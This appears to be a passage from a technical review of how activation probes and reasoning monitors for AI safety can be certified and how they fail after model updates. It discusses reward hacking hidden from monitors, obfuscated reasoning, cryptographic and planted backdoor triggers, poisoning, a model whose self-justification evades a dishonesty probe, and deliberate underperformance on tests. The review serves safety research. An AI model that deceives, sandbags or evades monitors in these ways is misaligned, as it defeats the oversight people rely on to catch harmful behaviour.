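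Comparing the two models' activations directly is not a reliable check either. On a standard similarity measure that equals 1 for matching representations, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-alarm rate tripled. Setting thresholds for a looser target of 5% false alarms reduced the problem, but six of the 18 cases still failed. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not solve it either, as the network failed in seven of the nine first-phase cases.

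The study's two phases differ in input format and prompts as well as in training stage, so it can't establish that the first round of instruction training breaks a threshold and later rounds are mostly safe. When Shire and Kim read only the last token instead of averaging over the message, three second-phase cases changed between passing and failing, or between failing in one direction and the other. But they cite a concurrent anonymous study of two other model families, which also found that thresholds move less when the model has already had post-training. The pattern is therefore plausible enough to use in planning, but the evidence isn't strong enough to certify it.

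### Which fine-tuning does the damage

The hypothetical deployer wants to train its model further on customer records. This most resembles the study's controlled fine-tuning runs, in which Shire and Kim trained Mistral 7B for 25, 100 or 400 steps on one of three datasets: Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and two safety datasets. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. One safety dataset contained some of the test prompts, so the comparison between Alpaca and the other, PKU-SafeRLHF, is more trustworthy.

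Safety training with PKU-SafeRLHF did far more damage than training with Alpaca. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.6 times with Alpaca. Shire and Kim correctly predicted that safety training would do more damage at all three training lengths. They also predicted that damage would not shrink as training went on, but with every dataset it was largest after 25 steps. Each combination had only one training run, so chance may explain part of this. Still, a certificate that permits "up to 100 steps of fine-tuning" would rely on a poor measure of an update's size.

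The geometry helps to explain the difference, since only movement along the probe's direction changes its scores. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average harmless activation had moved by 51 units, where a unit is the ordinary spread of one feature. The cosine between that movement and the probe's direction was 0.041, and multiplying the two gives about 2.1 units along the probe's direction. With Alpaca, a movement of 29 units and a cosine of −0.001 give about −0.04 units. Both movements were nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, but safety training still moved harmless prompts towards the harmful side.

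Shire and Kim suggest this explanation but do not demonstrate it. If they are right, the risk to the probe depends more on whether the new data concern the property it detects than on how long the deployer trains the model. Training on customer records about invoices would then be less risky than training on a hundred examples of polite refusals.

### Predictions made before the results

Shire and Kim recorded 107 predictions, of which 69 held and 24 failed. The other 14 were unsupported, refuted or never given a verdict. By their own count, 17 of the successes were bookkeeping checks or followed from algebra, and in at least 16 of the failures they had predicted a larger effect than the data showed. The record is in a private repository, so readers can't fully check the dates without asking for its logs. The record is still much more informative than a paper that reports only successes.

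Shire and Kim's central prediction concerned a two-moment model, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. It shifts and rescales the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counts how many exceed the threshold. They predicted that this would give the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of 63 second-phase cases (seven layers for each of the nine updates). It did so in 90.5% of cases. Shifting the scores without rescaling them was that accurate in 73.0%.

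Many of those cases were easy because the rate hardly changed. In the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the statistical model was close enough in 17, and the shift alone was close enough in nine. More importantly for a certificate, the statistical model takes its new mean and spread from running the updated model on the same prompts for which it then calculates the false-alarm rate. As Shire and Kim acknowledge, it explains the change but doesn't forecast it. Someone certifying an update before training would not have the new mean and spread.

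A related check is useful between finishing an update and releasing it. The deployer runs stored harmless prompts through the new model, measures the mean and spread of their scores, and puts both into the bell-curve formula. Across 156 combinations of model, data and layer in the first phase, this check flagged 91.8% of damaged thresholds and cleared 89.8% of undamaged ones, when judged on separate prompts. The AUROC criteria flagged 1.9% of the damaged ones.

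Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the threshold did about as well, flagging 93.6% and clearing 88.6%. The formula should help more with a smaller store. Among 100 harmless requests, the deployer expects only one to exceed the threshold, which is too few for counting to be reliable, but 100 requests are enough to estimate the mean to within about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Duan's benchmark includes a predictor that is closer to a real forecast because it uses only features available before anyone evaluates the update. But it predicts the change in AUROC, which barely moved in any of Shire and Kim's 18 cases. Shire and Kim cite larger losses in ranking elsewhere, with a median AUROC drop of 0.037 over 720 LoRA cases in Duan's benchmark and average drops of 0.051 to 0.097 in work by Bakker and Louizos, and they cannot explain the difference. For the hypothetical deployer, a drop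 of 0.037 would cut detection at a 1% false alarm rate from 80% to about 50%.

A check based on ordinary harmless prompts can miss damage to the probe's performance on other prompts. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the false-alarm rate rose by only 17% on ordinary prompts but more than doubled on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controls the update and trains the model to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, three of five attempts evaded both the AUROC criteria and the check on harmless prompts. Between 47 and 99 labelled harmful prompts per category were enough to detect these attacks, but Shire and Kim designed that test after seeing the attacks.

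### Refitting the probe

A deployer that has kept its labelled requests can refit the probe on the new model, but often won't need to. Across 16 sets of layers, refitting improved the AUROC by a median of only 0.002, so the updates had shifted the scores but not destroyed the separation between the classes. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cases.

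Resetting the threshold may not restore the old detection rate, however. After Mistral's base-to-instruct update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the reset threshold, down from 40% before the update. If an update has weakened the probe's separation of the two classes, no threshold can restore it, and retraining the probe is worthwhile. In 42 such cases in Duan's benchmark, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

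*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) claims that a difference-of-means probe built from ten pairs of compliant and violating texts can be recalibrated to a changed model with negligible effort. The probe was built for an audit of detectors that check text against written rules, such as limits on how long a company may keep personal data. It had an AUROC of 0.952 when tested on the kind of data it was built from.

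In addition to the ten pairs, Sadhu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the layer and set the threshold. When they applied one threshold across different domains, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection rose to between 77% and 94%. Even within its own domain, the probe falls well short of the required AUROC of 0.987. A refit on only ten pairs can show whether the new model still carries a signal, but it would not satisfy the deployer.

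The audit also found that deleting or replacing the written rule left the accuracy of every guard model and probe unchanged. The detectors were responding to signs of wrongdoing in general, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.896 on the same benchmark. If a deployer refits a probe on the old labels and recovers the old score, the probe again detects whatever it detected before, which may not be the property named on the certificate.

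### Changes in hardware and rounding

Activations can change even when the weights don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) used 768 sentiment and spam probes on three open models to test whether this matters. Khatri trained each probe at one batch size and number format, then applied it at others.

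For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. These changes went in both directions about equally, so they hardly affect detection or false-alarm rates. But at a million requests a day, about 760 verdicts would change, which matters if a user appeals and the deployer tries to reproduce the alarm. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

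Probes that read the model's own answer are less stable. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the model's words by the twentieth token in a quarter of cases. Where the two runs produced different tokens, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where the tokens matched. The probe was reading different text, so the remedy is to make the text reproducible.

Changing the number format can make the activations unusable. In float16, another 16-bit format, the activations of Gemma 3 4B grew too large to represent, and most of the stored values were not valid numbers. Changing the graphics card seems safer. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two generations of Nvidia hardware and found that the false-alarm rate differed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

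### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer, and a second language model can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Such a monitor depends on the watched model continuing to write down what it is doing, rather than on the geometry of its activations, but further training can change either one.

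*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, presents 13 evaluations to track this. Some add a hint to a question and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others use mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solutions, and look for one of them in the reasoning. The rest give the model a chance to misbehave, for example with a programming task that it can pass only by cheating.

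In most cases, the score is the detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor does not flag. Guessing at random gives 0.25. Like the AUROC, the score does not fix an operating point. A monitor with 80% detection and 1% false alarms scores 0.79, and so does one with 89% detection and 11% false alarms.

Guan and colleagues applied the evaluations to checkpoints from early versions of two large runs of reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its results), one for OpenAI's o3 and one for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, monitorability rose at the start and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked fall in the middle of the Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. During the o3 run, monitorability fell on three of the simpler evaluations, in two cases probably because the model had started to reason less.

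They conclude that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at that scale, but stress that they studied only two runs. Their results describe past training and don't predict the next run. The results do suggest that a developer could write a warning sign into a certificate, stating that the old score is no longer good evidence if a planned change will shorten the reasoning, for example through a length penalty.

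Guan and colleagues also checked that their evaluations could detect damage. When they rewarded a smaller model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its overall score dropped sharply, and its reasoning sometimes shrank to filler words such as "Weasel". Penalising only the mention of three specific topics lowered the score on just one of the 13 evaluations. That drop could easily have gone unnoticed in an average, so a certificate should state a minimum score for each evaluation that matters.

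### Forecasting from the reward

A developer knows the reward before training starts, so a rule based on the reward could give advance warning. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes a rule that separates rewards that conflict with readable reasoning from those that are neutral towards it or favour it. In one example, a model has to keep track of a series of coin flips but loses reward for long reasoning. It needs the intermediate results to answer correctly, so it abbreviates them until a reader can no longer tell for certain what they mean.

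*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewards on the final output can lead a model to obfuscate its reasoning, so the simplest precaution, never rewarding or penalising the reasoning, is not always enough. This can happen in two ways. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may generalise and make its reasoning look safe as well. And because the model writes its answer after its reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning can make an innocent-looking answer more likely, so a reward for the answer strengthens both.

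A reward can also damage monitorability simply by being wrong. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on tasks whose reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model earned reward only for exceeding it. In another, the model had to judge two equally good answers but earned the most reward for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. The third task rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others.

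The models learned to exploit the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct one. Yet the monitor flagged only 18% of the violations. In the first task, models wrote about staying within the word limit, a topic they took from the prompt, and then produced answers up to three times too long, as they had learned to do from the reward.

The monitor in these experiments saw the instructions and the reasoning but not the answer. The result shows that the reasoning alone may not reveal such violations, though anyone who saw the answer could have detected them by counting the words. Guan and colleagues likewise found that monitors generally did best when they could read everything the model produced. Forecasting is difficult here because the developer would have to know that the reward is wrong, and would then presumably fix it.

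Even a sound forecast can fail if the training doesn't go to plan. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, which was at least the second such incident. A certificate that assumed no such exposure would have been invalid without anyone knowing. Assumptions about training therefore need their own checks, such as an automated test that the code computing the reward never receives the reasoning.

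Some researchers want to train for monitorability directly. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from past results what the reward favoured, then added that description to the prompts during training. The models began to mention the faulty reward in their reasoning, and the monitorability score rose by an average of 0.24 or 0.42, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes the general case for this approach and proposes concentrating on the least informative reasoning. It also warns that such training could make a model better at choosing when its reasoning is legible. If that happened, the score would rise while the evidence behind it got weaker.

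### Pathways in *Loss of Oversight*

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines how such problems could affect oversight as a whole. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues draw on interviews with 25 experts and identify more than twenty ways current methods could degrade. They conclude that today's oversight depends on properties of AI systems that developers could easily lose.

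Readable reasoning is the most valuable of these properties, and new architectures could remove it. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, describes models that would reason entirely in their internal state instead of in text, and notes that experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant. Developers could still monitor a model's actions alone, but this works best when harmful actions are easy to recognise. Tests before release are already becoming less informative because models increasingly recognise them and behave differently.

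Two of the pathways directly affect certificates for probes. First, future models might store what they learn differently, by keeping memories as vectors or updating their weights between sessions. The usual certificate identifies one set of weights, so it would not stay valid for a model that changes its weights every day. Second, the activations might drift. In a post about the report, Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's internal concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether this makes it harder to train good probes afterwards. Refitting a probe would not help if the new model no longer represented harm in a way that a linear probe could read.

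The report rates how likely and how severe each pathway is, but these ratings are judgements, not measured frequencies. Its advice to developers is more useful to someone writing a certificate. It recommends that they state which properties their safety claims rely on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". It also recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. This conflicts somewhat with proposals to train a model's reasoning to be easier to monitor. A developer who trains the reasoning this way needs another source of evidence, unaffected by the training, to check whether it worked.

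### Deciding what an update requires

Nobody can yet forecast a probe's false-alarm rate after a model update, so the deployer can instead certify a procedure, promising in advance to keep the new version out of service until the probe passes a fixed series of checks. Some regulators already approve planned changes to medical software under similar arrangements.

The deployer first runs the new model on 10,000 stored harmless requests that were not used to set the threshold. By the earlier calculation, up to 83 alarms are acceptable. If there are more, the deployer resets the threshold using a separate store of harmless requests, then counts the alarms on the original 10,000 again.

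In either case, the deployer then measures detection on labelled harmful requests never used for training, separately for each category of harm. This step is necessary even when there are few false alarms, as the Mistral v0.2 update showed. If an update raises all scores by half a standard deviation, moving the threshold from 2.326 to 2.826 restores 80% detection, and the deployer can keep the old probe. If the update instead reduces the separation from 3.17 to 2.7, the old probe can detect at most 65% of harmful requests at 1% false alarms, and the deployer has to fit a new one.

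| Change | Old certificate | What the deployer does |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size or graphics card, for a probe that reads requests | Still valid | Records the new settings |
| Number format, with the same weights | Suspended | Looks for invalid values, then repeats both measurements |
| Weights, system prompt or input format, with enough detection at 1% false alarms | Void | Keeps the probe, resets the threshold if necessary and issues a new certificate |
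| The same changes, with too little detection at 1% false alarms | Void | Refits the probe on stored labels, trying other layers if necessary, and tests it again |
| A model whose activation vectors have a different length | Void | Trains a new probe, because the old weights no longer fit |
| Any further training of a model whose reasoning is the evidence | Void | Repeats every monitorability evaluation and checks that the reward code never received the reasoning |

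A deployer that rents its model from another company can follow this procedure only if that company announces each update beforehand and gives it access to the new activations.

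## Checking what no advance certificate can promise

A deployer that repeats its tests after every update still sees only its stored requests and the one score its probe computes for each. Four papers from 2026 offer proofs that some failures escape checks like these. Each proof assumes something about the model and limits what the checker may look at, so a reviewer has to ask how often the assumption holds and whether real checkers face that limit.

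*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) illustrates how much the first question can matter. It measured how often the central condition held for one of its own guarantees, which concerns how text embeddings (vectors that represent a text) respond to edits. The proof was valid for every input, but the condition held for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs. Impossibility proofs need the same kind of measurement before anyone relies on them.

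### Failures that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies testers who send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. The premise is that an unsafe model behaves badly on certain trigger inputs and is otherwise identical to a safe one. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in use. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, a random sample of m test inputs contains no trigger, and the tester then has no way of telling the two models apart. Srivastava derives a lower limit on how well any method can estimate the harm in use:

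average error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Here L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit applies to whichever of the two models the method handles worse.

Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs but 30% of inputs in deployment, and always cause the maximum harm. A test on 10,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. Any estimate of the harm from such a test will be off by at least 6.8 percentage points on average for one of the two models. The tester would need about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger.

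This premise probably holds quite often. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include little snow and whose owner lives somewhere snowy. But a tester who thinks of snow can avoid this problem by testing in snow. The limit applies to testers who draw inputs at random from the test distribution.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. In the proof, the triggers are scattered so evenly over all possible inputs that no choice is better than any other. But triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so with one trigger in 100,000 inputs, the guaranteed error is only about two millionths. Srivastava acknowledges this and uses cryptography to make triggers that are common in use but that testers can't find in a reasonable time, because they lack a secret key held by whoever supplies the inputs in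 use. This describes sabotage by someone who planted the mechanism, not a model that went wrong by accident. Srivastava states that the bounds concern worst cases and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

By Srivastava's formula, a tester needs 2,996 random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that occurs once in 1,000 inputs. So if about 3,000 random tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 inputs cause a failure. This applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

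### Changes that leave every accuracy figure intact

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that a weight on a coordinate the certification data never use can't be detected from accuracy figures. Their theorem relies on a similar gap between test data and use. A second theorem extends this to a coordinate that is nearly zero in the certification data. In their simulation, prediction coverage (how often a set of likely answers contains the right one) changed by less than 0.005 while the coordinate's standard deviation was at most 0.1.

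According to Shakhovska and her co-authors, their theorem does not apply to monitors that read gradients, weights or activations, or to those that examine the new inputs after deployment. It therefore does not apply to an activation probe used as a check on the model it monitors. But the probe's own certificate consists of a detection rate and a false-alarm rate measured on labelled requests, so the theorem applies fully to that certificate.

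For a linear probe, the deployer can easily do the missing check by computing how much of the weight vector w lies along directions in which the certification activations hardly vary. If activations in use move along such a direction, the scores shift in a way the test results would not have revealed. The deployer can find these weights, and see whether live traffic has started to move along those directions, without any labels.

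In larger models, reading the internals may not be enough. The researchers corrupted a text classifier's training data so that a rare phrase would steer its answers. The attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while accuracy on validation data improved from 73% to 89%. A structural measure of changes in the features that drive the classifier's decisions rose from 0.10 to 0.18. This is below the acceptable limit of 0.20 set elsewhere in the paper, so the corrupted classifier would have passed, even though the researchers present the rise as the signal that reveals the attack.

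They repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. It succeeded almost every time, but neither the prediction figures nor the structural audit on clean inputs showed any sign of it. The audit measured which words influenced the model's answers, and the clean inputs did not contain the phrase that set off the attack. The researchers report this as a limit of their framework.

They also conclude that certifying against this kind of failure requires access to the model's internals. That is stronger than what they prove, because the theorem only covers data drawn from the certification distribution. A tester without access who tries strange inputs might guess one that activates the dormant coordinate, and then see the failure in the outputs. Access to the internals makes such inputs easier to find.

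### Triggers that no probe can learn to predict

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, makes a claim that would be more damaging to probes, because it applies to monitors that do read activations. The argument relies on pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones without knowing that key. Cryptographers can build them if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

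Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly the inputs that such a function selects. Anyone who could efficiently learn from examples to predict these inputs better than chance could also distinguish the function from a random one, which by assumption no efficient procedure can do. Haralambiev argues that a probe is just another efficient predictor, since the model computes its activations efficiently from the input. No probe, linear or otherwise, could therefore do better than 50% on new inputs.

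The last step doesn't follow. The model computes its activations using the secret key, which is built into its weights, and it has to compute whether an input is a trigger to act on it. If the answer appears anywhere in the activations as a single number, a linear probe can read that number and be right every time. Haralambiev notes in an appendix that the proof assumes no one can inspect the weights. To cover someone who can, it would need a further cryptographic technique that hides how a program works, and Haralambiev leaves this as a conjecture. So the theorem limits monitors that read the text of a request, but doesn't establish a limit for those that read activations.

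The construction's misbehaviour would also be easy to detect. The triggers make up about half of all inputs, so a set of ten random tests would miss the misbehaviour less than once in a thousand attempts. It would still be hard to predict which inputs cause it, but everyone would know that the model was unsafe.

The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify its behaviour pushes it towards triggers of this complexity, and tests a simpler version of the idea on two altered models. Both gave hostile replies at least 94.9% of the time when asked about one harmless topic, and rarely or never otherwise. One replied with hostility directly, while the other first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user.

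This experiment used difference-of-means probes built from honest and dishonest answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" One of them read the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table gives the share of prompts that this probe flagged on Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers in each group.

| Layers | Model that is hostile directly | Model that justifies its hostility | Unmodified model |
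|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21, which Haralambiev emphasises | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 18–21 only | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| 29–31 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In layers 18 to 21, the probe worked as Haralambiev describes, catching the openly hostile model and missing the one that justified itself. In layers 29 to 31, it flagged everything, including the unmodified model, so it was useless. Every single-layer result is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that each is based on very few prompts.

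Another probe read the activations after the model had written its reply. It always flagged the openly hostile model but never flagged the justifying model. The justifying model averaged about 10 on a scale where dishonest examples averaged 0 and honest ones 1. The unmodified model scored about 0.55, so 10 is not a normal score for an honest model. An alarm for scores far outside the usual range in either direction might have caught it, although Haralambiev calibrated the probe slightly differently for this model, so the scores may not be fully comparable. The probe flagged the model every time when Haralambiev replaced its own justification with a hand-written one that had the same meaning, so the evasion depended on particular wording.

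None of this tests the theorem, because the trigger in the experiment was a topic, which a simple keyword filter could have predicted. Haralambiev lists the real complexity of such triggers as an open question. The experiment does support the more modest warning that a probe for signs of dishonesty can miss harmful behaviour that comes without those signs. The hypothetical deployer faces less of this risk because it trains its probe on labelled harmful requests, and a request stays harmful whatever the model writes about it. A developer who wants to detect a model's bad intentions has no such labels and must declare that the bad behaviour will look like dishonesty.

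### When a probe finds nothing

Safety claims often rest on null results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that this separates safety research from ordinary AI research, which only has to show that a system can do something. A safety researcher has to provide evidence that a behaviour is absent, including under untested conditions. The paper recommends treating each safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, which are tests that would probably have exposed the problem if it were there.

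Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains why a null result from a probe is weak evidence. The paper describes any observer, such as a probe, by the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. If a probe gives two requests different outputs, their activations must differ, but if it gives them the same output, the activations may still differ in a way the probe discards. A probe can therefore establish that a model represents a distinction, but only a probe that discards nothing it reads can establish that the model doesn't.

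A linear probe loses a lot of information because it ignores every difference at right angles to w. The alarm then reduces the score to a yes or a no. Taken literally, Mahran's premise of identical outputs seldom applies to the score, because two different requests almost never get exactly the same score. The premise fits the alarm much better, since all requests below the threshold get the same output. Mahran acknowledges that real discrimination is noisy and graded, and leaves open whether the results extend to it.

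A null result can support a considerably stronger conclusion if we assume something about the shape of the data. Suppose the deployer knows the covariance, estimates the squared separation from labelled requests, half of them harmful, and gets exactly zero. The error formula from the geometric predictions gives an upper limit on the true separation at 95% confidence, and the bell-curve formula converts that limit into the best possible detection rate.

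| Labelled requests | Upper limit on the separation | Best possible detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 6% |

If the deployer finds no signal with 1,000 labels, they can conclude that no probe on this layer would be worth having, as long as the two classes really are bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. If they find no signal with only 100 labels, a probe that catches more than half of harmful requests could still exist. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a report that contains only "we found no signal".

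Adding more labels cannot make the conclusion reliable if the assumption about shape is wrong. Suppose two features of the activations each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and a request is harmful when the two are equal. Both classes then have the same mean, so a difference-of-means probe cannot tell them apart, while a classifier that multiplies the two features is always right. A reviewer should therefore treat a null result as evidence only about the kind of probe and the layer tested.

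Mahran reaches a similar conclusion about behavioural tests. If a model can draw every distinction that its evaluator can, it can answer exactly as a weaker model would, and no test of its answers will reveal the difference. Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but a developer who uses them to argue that it lacks one has to assume that the model is cooperating. The proof shows only that this imitation is possible, not that a model would attempt it, or that it could compute the answers it needs to give and knows enough about the evaluator to succeed.

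The concealment researchers have studied so far has usually been imperfect. Mahran cites work by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. The models' scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, apparently because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a monitor read the reasoning of models that were deliberately underperforming. It approved 16–36% of the successful attempts when the models knew about the monitor, and 2–6% when they didn't. However, these models were following instructions, and researchers can't count concealment they fail to detect.

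In Mahran's theory, a second monitor helps only if it can tell apart at least one pair of requests that the existing monitors confuse. Two probes trained on the same labels and neighbouring layers may miss nearly the same requests, so the deployer should measure how much their misses overlap before counting them as two safeguards. Where a model might be shaping a monitor's input, Mahran recommends checking the monitor against a source that the model can't influence, such as a system log. A probe can also serve as this source, but only to the extent that the model can't shape its own activations.

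### Estimating risk with an imperfect probe

Srivastava also offers a positive result. Even a mediocre probe can be used to estimate how much harm a model causes in use, if the deployer applies it to enough cases and corrects for its errors. Let g be the detection rate plus the share of negative cases that the probe correctly leaves alone, minus 1. A perfect probe has g = 1 and a useless one g = 0. To estimate the risk to within e, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, Srivastava's theorem asks for

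n ≥ (18/(g²e²)) ln(12/η).

The number of cases needed scales with 1/(g²e²), so halving either g or e quadruples it. At 95% confidence, the constant multiplying this term is about 99. If e is 0.01, a probe with both rates at 0.9 therefore needs about 1.5 million cases, and one with both rates at 0.6 needs about 25 million.

However, the correction printed in the paper doesn't work. Suppose 10% of cases are triggers that always cause harm, the rest never do, and both of the probe's rates are 0.9. The true risk is 10%, but Srivastava's estimate approaches 1.2% as the deployer collects more cases. The formula combines the average harm in flagged and unflagged cases without accounting for how many cases are in each group. The deployer wouldn't need the probe in this example anyway. If it can measure the harm in each case directly, the plain average of about 18,400 random cases is accurate to within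 0.01 at 95% confidence.

The part of the argument that estimates how common the triggers are is sound, and this is where a probe saves work, because it needs no labels on live traffic. If q is the share of cases that the probe flags and f its false-alarm rate, then

estimated share of triggers = (q − f)/g.

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the share to within e at 95% confidence takes about 1.84/(g²e²) cases, or 29,000 for the first probe above and 461,000 for the second. If the deployer also knows the average harm with and without a trigger, it can estimate the risk at least as accurately as the share.

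The estimate depends on accurate values for the probe's detection and false-alarm rates, and collecting more traffic doesn't correct an error in either. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the deployer's probe detects 80% of harmful requests with 1% false alarms, so g is 0.79. The probe flags 1.08% of the traffic, and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. If a model update raises the false-alarm rate to 1.2% but the deployer still uses 1%, the formula returns 0.35%. If the rate instead falls to 0.9%, the formula returns a negative share. Testing the probe on 10,000 harmless requests leaves a standard error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate, as large as the share the deployer wants to estimate.

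The theorem also assumes that a trained probe already exists. Training one requires labelled examples of triggers, which a tester who has never seen a trigger doesn't have. Access to activations is therefore not enough for a tester in the situation that Srivastava's other theorems describe.

### What a certificate has to declare

A reviewer can use the following table to check whether a certificate states the assumptions it depends on. "More data" means more of the kind the deployer already has, unless otherwise noted.

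| Possible failure | Does more data help? | Does access to internals help? | Assumption to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour on inputs that are rare in tests and common in use | Yes, but about 3,000 random tests are needed for a one-in-1,000 trigger; deliberately chosen inputs can need far fewer | Only with labelled examples of the behaviour | The least common kind of input that the tests cover |
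| A weight on a direction that the test data never use | No; data from new sources can | Yes for a linear probe, whose weights anyone can inspect; not reliably for a whole model | Activations in use vary only along directions that the tests covered |
| A trigger planted with a secret key | No | Unknown, because the proof doesn't cover it | Nobody tampered with the weights or the training data |
| Harmful behaviour without the signs that the probe learned | No; labelled examples of the new behaviour can | Yes, once such labels exist | The training labels cover the behaviour that matters |
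| A signal that the probe discards | It strengthens the null result for that kind of probe only | Yes, through other layers and non-linear probes | How the property would appear in the activations |
| A model that imitates a weaker one in tests | No, if the imitation is exact | Possibly, if the model can't shape the activations | The model cooperates with the tests |
| A wrong false-alarm rate in an estimate of how common harm is | More traffic doesn't; more labelled harmless requests do | No | The probe's measured rates still hold on current traffic |

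## Testing the prediction once the probe exists

Once the probe is fitted, the deployer can test whether it meets the requirement of 80% detection at 1% false alarms, and whether the advance prediction was accurate. If the prediction was inaccurate, the deployer can still use a probe that meets the requirement, but has less reason to trust the next prediction.

### The order of the test

1. Before scoring any test request, the deployer writes down the predicted detection rate, a range for it and the pass mark. In the earlier example, a pilot with 1,000 labels predicted about 83%, with a range of 78% to 87%, and the pass mark is 80%.
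2. The deployer divides the labelled requests by source, so that requests from one user, or paraphrases of one request, all go to training, to threshold setting or to the final test.
3. It sets the threshold using harmless requests only.
4. It measures detection, and counts false alarms again, on requests it hasn't used before.
5. It compares the results with the prediction.

A random split can put near-copies of training requests in the test set. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also occurred in its training set. A check was needed to show that removing them made little difference in this case, where detection with a 5% limit on false alarms fell from 71.9% to 70.7%.

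### Setting the threshold

Suppose the deployer has already fixed a threshold and runs 299 independent harmless requests through the probe. If the true false-alarm rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no alarms would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Zero alarms therefore shows at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For a limit α, the number of cases needed is

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α),

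which gives 2,995 cases for a limit of 0.1%. This is the exact binomial calculation again, and it needs far fewer cases than Hoeffding's formula.

The binomial test requires a threshold chosen without looking at the test cases, while the rank method uses the same harmless cases to choose and certify the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) calls the rank method an "umbrella algorithm" because it works with any classifier that produces a score.

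With 3,000 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, the deployer sets the threshold at the 21st highest score and raises an alarm only for scores above it. If no scores are tied, exactly 20 of the 3,000 cases trigger alarms. This threshold is unlikely to let more than 1% of all harmless requests trigger alarms. That would happen only if it were lower than the ideal threshold, which exactly 1% of all harmless requests exceed. The deployer's threshold can be lower than the ideal one only if 20 or fewer of the 3,000 cases score above the ideal one. The expected number is 30, and the chance of 20 or fewer is about 3.5%. With the threshold at the 22nd highest score, the corresponding chance would exceed 5%.

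Letting exactly 30 of the 3,000 cases (1%) trigger alarms would leave the true rate above 1% about 55% of the time. Simulations in the 2016 paper confirm that matching the measured rate to the limit doesn't reliably keep the true rate within it.

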